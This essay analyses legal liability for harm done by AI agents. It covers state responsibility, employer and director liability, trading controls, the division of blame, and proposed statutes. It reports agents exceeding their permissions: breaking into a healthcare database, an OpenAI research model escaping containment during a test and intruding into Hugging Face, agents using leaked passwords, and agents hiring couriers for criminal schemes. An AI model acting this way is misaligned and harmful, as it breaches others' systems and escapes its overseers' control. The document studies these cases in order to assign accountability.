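When controls fail, states, firms and individuals answer for the harm under separate rules. Suppose an intelligence officer hires a security company to break into a foreign bank, and the company's AI agent carries out the break-in. The officer's state may owe reparation to the bank's state, the company may owe the bank compensation, and the officer may go to prison. It is also possible that nobody is responsible, for example when ten unconnected firms each obey a limit but their agents together cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

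### When a state is responsible

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state answers for the conduct of its organs, such as its army and ministries, and of any body that its law empowers to use public authority, such as a company that runs a prison. It answers for them even when they exceed their orders, as long as they act in their official capacity. A defence ministry that deploys an AI agent therefore cannot escape responsibility by showing that the agent violated its instructions.

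The conduct of private parties counts as a state's own only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts what they did. The control must be close. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and supplied the contra rebels and helped choose their targets. But it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show that American officials had directed those particular acts.

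A state that gives a private company lawful instructions does not normally take on the risk that the company will carry them out unlawfully. Under the commission's commentary, the state's responsibility depends on whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If a ministry hires a company to break into a foreign server and the company's agent crashes the server, the crash is incidental. If the ministry only wanted its own website tested and the agent broke into a foreign bank's network, the ministry can argue that the break-in was not the state's act.

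The same rules apply to the agent that guarded State A's power grid and wiped a hospital's servers. State A is responsible if one of its ministries ran the agent. If a private electricity company ran it, State A is responsible only if it gave the company public authority to defend the grid, directed the response, or later adopted the response as its own.

An attack by a private company's agent is not automatically attributable to the company's home state. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups suing five AI companies allege that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. The press linked that intrusion to OpenAI. OpenAI is a private company with no public authority to hack, so the intrusion was not an act of the United States unless American officials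 directed or adopted it. The US government's regulation of OpenAI and purchases of its products do not change this.

Australia might still have a complaint about what the United States failed to do. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court did not find that Albania had laid them. More generally, it said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

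Lawyers call this duty due diligence. It requires reasonable effort, not a guaranteed result. The *Tallinn Manual* experts thought it applies to cyber operations with serious consequences, but most did not think a state must monitor its networks to prevent them. A company's first unexpected intrusion would therefore rarely put its home state in breach. The case against the state would be much stronger if the company's agents kept entering foreign systems after the government learned of it, and the government could have stopped them but did nothing. The United Kingdom, among others, doubts that customary law yet contains a specific duty of this kind for cyberspace.

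Even where the duty applies, the state is responsible for its own inaction, not for the intrusion. The victim can demand that the state act and may be able to take countermeasures, but a failure of diligence does not amount to an armed attack.

### Why agents are not employees

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them carefully. The doctrine assumes that the employee is a person who committed a wrong, and an AI agent is not a person. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that the legal relationship between a principal and an agent requires both to consent, which a language model cannot do.

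Courts also look at how much control the employer had, since a firm is not usually liable in this way for an independent contractor. It is unclear how this test applies to an AI agent. The firm can switch the agent off at any moment, which is more control than it has over any employee, but it may not know what the agent will do next.

A court can often avoid these questions by treating the agent's conduct as the firm's own. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The claim was for careless misinformation, so the tribunal didn't have to find that anybody meant to mislead him.

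Mukherjee and Chang point to a much older precedent in Roman law. A slave was not a legal person, but people who traded with one could sue the master. The master owed the full amount if he had ordered the transaction. Otherwise, he owed no more than the value of the property he had put under the slave's management. A similar cap might work for contracts that an AI agent makes, because the other party can ask how much the agent may spend. It would work poorly for accidents, since an agent with a budget of $500 can crash a system worth millions.

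A victim can also sue the firm for its own carelessness. Gabison and Xian distinguish negligent selection, such as using an agent without checking whether it suits the task, from negligent supervision, failing to reasonably monitor or control it. When an agent recruits other agents, nobody at the firm has selected them, so the victim would more naturally claim negligent supervision.

Both claims depend on whether the firm should have foreseen the harm. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that published incidents have already made it foreseeable that an agent will exceed its instructions, so a firm cannot use an agent's unpredictability as an excuse. This argument is persuasive for firms that give an agent broad access to outside systems. It is less persuasive for a shop whose agent only answers customers' emails, because break-ins by hacking agents are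 weak evidence that an email agent will exceed its instructions.

Directors can be personally liable too, though usually to the company, not to the victims. In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk. Directors of a company that depends on AI agents could face a similar suit if they never arranged to receive reports on those agents. Blycha and colleagues go further, arguing that directors ought to know about agents that staff use without approval. Under Delaware law, however, a shareholder has to show bad faith, so even a poor monitoring system may protect the board.

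### Controls that trading firms must already have

Trading firms had specific duties to control their algorithms long before AI agents existed. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. They must block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the broker as a whole. They must also give surveillance staff immediate reports of trades. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

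Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule. On 1 August 2012 its software sent more than four million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. A technician had not installed new code on one of eight servers, and this omission reactivated an old program that kept buying and selling. In 45 minutes Knight traded 397 million shares, and it lost more than $460 million. Before trading began, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them.

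The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million because the firm lacked adequate controls, including one that compared its total exposure with its capital. The SEC did not have to find that anyone intended the trades. A regulator could use the same approach against a firm whose AI agent trades far beyond the firm's means.

The European Union imposes similar duties on firms that use algorithms to trade. These firms must limit the price, value and number of their orders, and have a "kill" function that can cancel all their open orders at once. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem. The controls must also prevent any use of the algorithms that breaches the Market Abuse Regulation, so a firm has to look for false signals as well as excessive orders.

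These rules reduce the need to prove intent but do not replace the law on manipulation, because an agent could place and withdraw false bids for 50,000 shares without exceeding any capital limit. In futures markets, the CFTC can penalise a registered firm for failing to supervise diligently, without proving that anyone manipulated the market. The comparable SEC provision applies only to a broker that fails to supervise another person who commits a violation, which leaves out AI agents. Congress could close this gap without changing the definition of manipulation.

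Outside finance, most companies have no equivalent duty. A retailer whose agent sends a million requests to other websites does not have to set a total limit or certify its controls each year.

### Dividing the blame

California's AB 316, the state law that LASST invoked against OpenAI, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the competitor sues over the customer list that the startup founder's agent copied with a leaked password, the founder can't argue in defense that the agent made the decision.

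The founder can still argue that the break-in was unforeseeable, that it did not cause the competitor's loss, or that somebody else was more at fault. Although AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the machine, the developer, deployer and user can still blame each other.

The fairest way to divide blame is by what the developer, the deployer and the user could each have prevented. The developer controls training and can test whether the agent uses other people's passwords. The deployer decides which systems the agent can reach, and the user writes the task. If the developer's tests had shown that the agent used leaked passwords, and the developer sold it without a warning, most of the blame belongs to the developer. It would shift to the deployer if the developer had supplied a working block on using such passwords and the deployer switched it off.

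Suppose the competitor loses $200,000, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the user. In California, the competitor can normally collect its whole financial loss from any of them. If it collects from the developer, the developer can seek $60,000 from the deployer and $40,000 from the user, but it bears their shares if they are bankrupt. This rule protects victims and gives a developer a reason to check who is using its agents, but it can also make a company pay mainly because it is wealthy.

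If the competitor sued under product liability, it might not have to prove carelessness. A manufacturer is usually liable for a defective product even if it was careful, though for design defects some courts ask whether a safer design was available. Gabison and Xian note that software is partly a product and partly a service, and that services usually fall under negligence. They think negligence, possibly with vicarious liability, may suit agents better as the agents become more autonomous.

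Developers worry about risks they cannot measure, because they do not know how customers will use an agent. Gabison and Xian suggest that courts and legislatures first settle who is liable, and that developers and customers can then redistribute the cost by contract. This works best between large companies that can negotiate. A small shop will probably have to accept the developer's terms. A contract between developer and customer also cannot take away a third party's right to sue.

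In 2025, US senators Durbin and Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product-liability claim for harm from AI systems (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). The U.S. Senate text has separate sections on developers, deployers, and unconscionable limits on liability. A critic in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

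Some people may not know they are helping an agent break the law. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes agents that hire people through online job platforms for physical tasks. A courier who delivers a sealed parcel for an agent may be helping with a theft. Under existing criminal law, his guilt would probably depend on what he knew. Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. That seems harsh on the courier, who has less information than anyone else in the scheme and little power to prevent the crime.

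### Ten firms that each obey the limit

All these rules assume that somebody did something wrong. Suppose an exchange sets the daily settlement price of milk futures from trades in the last two minutes. It forbids any trader to sell more than 1,000 contracts in that time, because a larger sale would distort the price. Ten unconnected firms use agents from different developers, and each agent has learned that selling usually costs less in the closing minutes. One day each agent sells 300 contracts in those minutes, for a total of 3,000. The settlement price collapses, and dairy farmers whose contracts pay that price lose $3 million. The price recovers by the next morning.

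A single firm that sold 3,000 contracts would have broken the limit, but these ten firms did not, because traders' sales count together only if the traders are connected or acting together. Selling 300 contracts in a market that can absorb 1,000 is not reckless enough to count as disorderly trading, and none of the firms had the intent that price manipulation requires.

A negligence claim would also be hard to win, since each firm might have tested its agent, capped its sales and monitored every order. Causation would be hard to prove too. Any four firms' sales would have exceeded 1,000 contracts, so the price would still have fallen if any one firm had sold nothing. US courts are also often reluctant to make defendants compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

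Krook describes two familiar problems of responsibility. A "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004, arises when nobody can predict or control what a machine does. The "many hands" problem arises when so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. The milk case is harder than either, because even if every agent was predictable and investigators could trace every contract, they might find only ten lawful sales and no wrongdoing.

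English nuisance law offers one way to find a wrong when several people's acts combine to cause harm. In *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), a judge imagined a hundred people each leaving a wheelbarrow in a passage. One wheelbarrow might bother nobody, but none of the hundred could use the harmlessness of his own as a defence. In *Lambton v Mellish* (1894), two showmen played organs near a man's house. The judge held that if each knew what the other was doing, each was answerable for the combined noise.

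The ten firms did not know about each other on the first day. If they all repeated their actions after the exchange published what had happened, they would look much more like the showmen. The analogy is limited because these cases concerned land and noise, not prices, but it suggests a sensible distinction between a firm that could not have known about the total and one that ignored it.

Legislators who wanted to prevent the harm, or compensate the farmers, could choose among several remedies.

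| Remedy | What it encourages firms to do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | Sell less when others may be selling | They pay for choices they could not see |
| Strict liability | Sell less and buy insurance | Careful firms pay as well as careless ones |
| Limit on the combined total | Sell before the limit is full | The regulator must know the safe total |
| Duty to report exposure | Avoid crowded times | They may use the totals to coordinate |

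Shared liability would divide the farmers' loss in proportion to sales, so each firm would pay $300,000. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court similarly let women harmed by a drug recover from manufacturers according to market share, because the women could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. But each of those manufacturers had allegedly sold a dangerous drug, whereas each of the ten firms made a sale that was harmless alone.

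An equal share also charges each firm too little. Suppose each contract above 1,000 adds $1,500 to the farmers' loss. One firm's 300 contracts then add $450,000, but the firm pays only $300,000. If selling at the close saves the firm $400,000, it will still sell, even though the sale costs the farmers more than the firm gains. Charging every firm $450,000 would correct this, but it would collect $4.5 million for a loss of $3 million.

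Under strict liability, the farmers would not have to prove carelessness. They would still have to show that the firms caused the loss, so a court would need a rule for dividing it among the firms. A firm would have a stronger incentive to avoid causing losses than under negligence, because it couldn't escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care. It might also use its agent less. Blycha and colleagues object that firms would have no practical way to manage or insure such a large exposure unless new systems could trace and limit what agents do. Ordinary traders might also leave the market at busy times, when farmers most need them.

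Of these remedies, only a limit on the combined total could stop the sale before it did harm. The exchange already receives every order, so it could refuse any that took total sales in the last two minutes above 1,000 contracts. Agents might then race to sell first, or sell just before the two minutes began. The exchange could avoid the race by giving each firm an allowance of 100 contracts and letting firms trade their allowances. It would still have to estimate how much the market could absorb, which changes from day to day.

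Ten agents might instead trade on several exchanges, none of which receives all the orders. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes monitoring at several levels. Each firm would control its own models, while software run by regulators would examine anonymised data from many firms for signs of collusion or instability. Independent auditors would check the system. The regulator's software could detect ten agents selling at the same time, but it would also need the power to intervene within seconds.

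A duty to report exposure would require each firm to tell the regulator how much its agent might sell and in what circumstances. The regulator would publish the total without naming any firm. The CFTC already does something similar with its weekly figures on large traders' positions by category. A firm that saw 3,000 contracts due for sale at the close would have a reason to sell earlier. It could also no longer claim to know nothing of the other firms' sales, and knowledge of what others were doing mattered in *Lambton v Mellish*. However, competitors might use the figures to coordinate, and a firm may not know what a learning agent will do.

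The fairest arrangement for this market seems to be reporting, liability for firms that ignore the published total, and a combined limit in case the reports are wrong. This would not help the victims of the first collapse, who might need a compensation fund. The combined limit would be much harder to apply to computer intrusions, because no single body receives every request that agents send across the internet.

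### Proposals to change the law

After the 2026 intrusions, US lawmakers focused on the simpler problem of unintended harm caused by one company's agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents.

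Hawley had described the plan as covering reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, explains that a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. This standard appears to be lower than recklessness, since "should have known" is the language of negligence.

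Under these terms, prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. The company was measuring their hacking ability, so it knew they could hack. A trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, which a court could decide with expert evidence. That is a better question than whether someone secretly intended the break-in. But almost every capable coding agent can hack to some extent, so nearly every major developer would meet the knowledge requirement. One mistaken judgement about safeguards could then lead to a criminal conviction. It would be safer to reserve prison for recklessness and leave negligence to civil suits.

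Several Republican senators had a different objection. At the hearing that Hawley chaired in September, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China in AI. This argument concerns the burden of any new duty, and it applies less to a rule that punishes only reckless companies.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws. He suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent commits a cyberattack (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). The Act already lets some victims sue, but they can sue only the person who violated it. Ohm would also impose strict liability for deaths and serious physical injuries. Limiting strict liability to those harms makes it easier to insure, but Hugging Face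 and the dairy farmers would get nothing from it. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed another bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The United Kingdom has a similar gap, because its offence of unauthorised access requires intent. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether the law needs a new offence for people who, through recklessness or negligence, release a system that could do serious harm online. Such an offence would have the advantage of focusing on the moment when people made a decision. A jury would consider what the developer knew when it released or tested the agent, instead of looking for an intention behind a break-in days later.

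The word "release" would need a careful definition. OpenAI's research model escaped from a test, so an offence limited to products on sale would not cover the case that prompted the proposal. A definition broad enough to include failed containment might deter developers from running the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. Legislators could reduce that risk by protecting developers that follow an approved containment standard and report escapes promptly. They would also need to impose a separate duty to test, so that developers could not avoid prosecution by not testing.

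Investigators would also need records. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes a proposal that would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve evidence, including a copy of the model. Preserving this evidence would make it easier to rerun an agent and find out what its behaviour depended on.

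Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" method could help investigators interpret such evidence. They would examine the agent's predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care, as well as its pursuit of goals. They would then draw a graph linking the agent's conduct to the people who developed, adjusted, deployed or used the agent. In the case of the leaked password, the graph might show that the developer had trained the agent to persist after a refused login and that the deployer had removed a filter. A court could use both findings to divide the blame.

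The method works less well when evidence about a machine is used in place of evidence about a person. An agent may predict a harm that its developer never considered, and a strong safety system may fail because a user deliberately defeated it. Experts could also disagree about which links in the graph mattered most. In the milk market, the graph would connect ten agents to ten firms, but it would not show why any firm should have sold less.

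Blycha and colleagues propose identifying the responsible party before anything goes wrong, through a register that ties every agent to a legal person. Software would check each action against the agent's legal authority and could withdraw that authority. The register would help a victim who can't tell whose agent caused the damage, as Hugging Face could not for several days. But the people most likely to misuse an agent have the least reason to register it, so the register would work only if other companies refused to deal with unregistered agents. Even that would not keep out hackers, who connect without permission.
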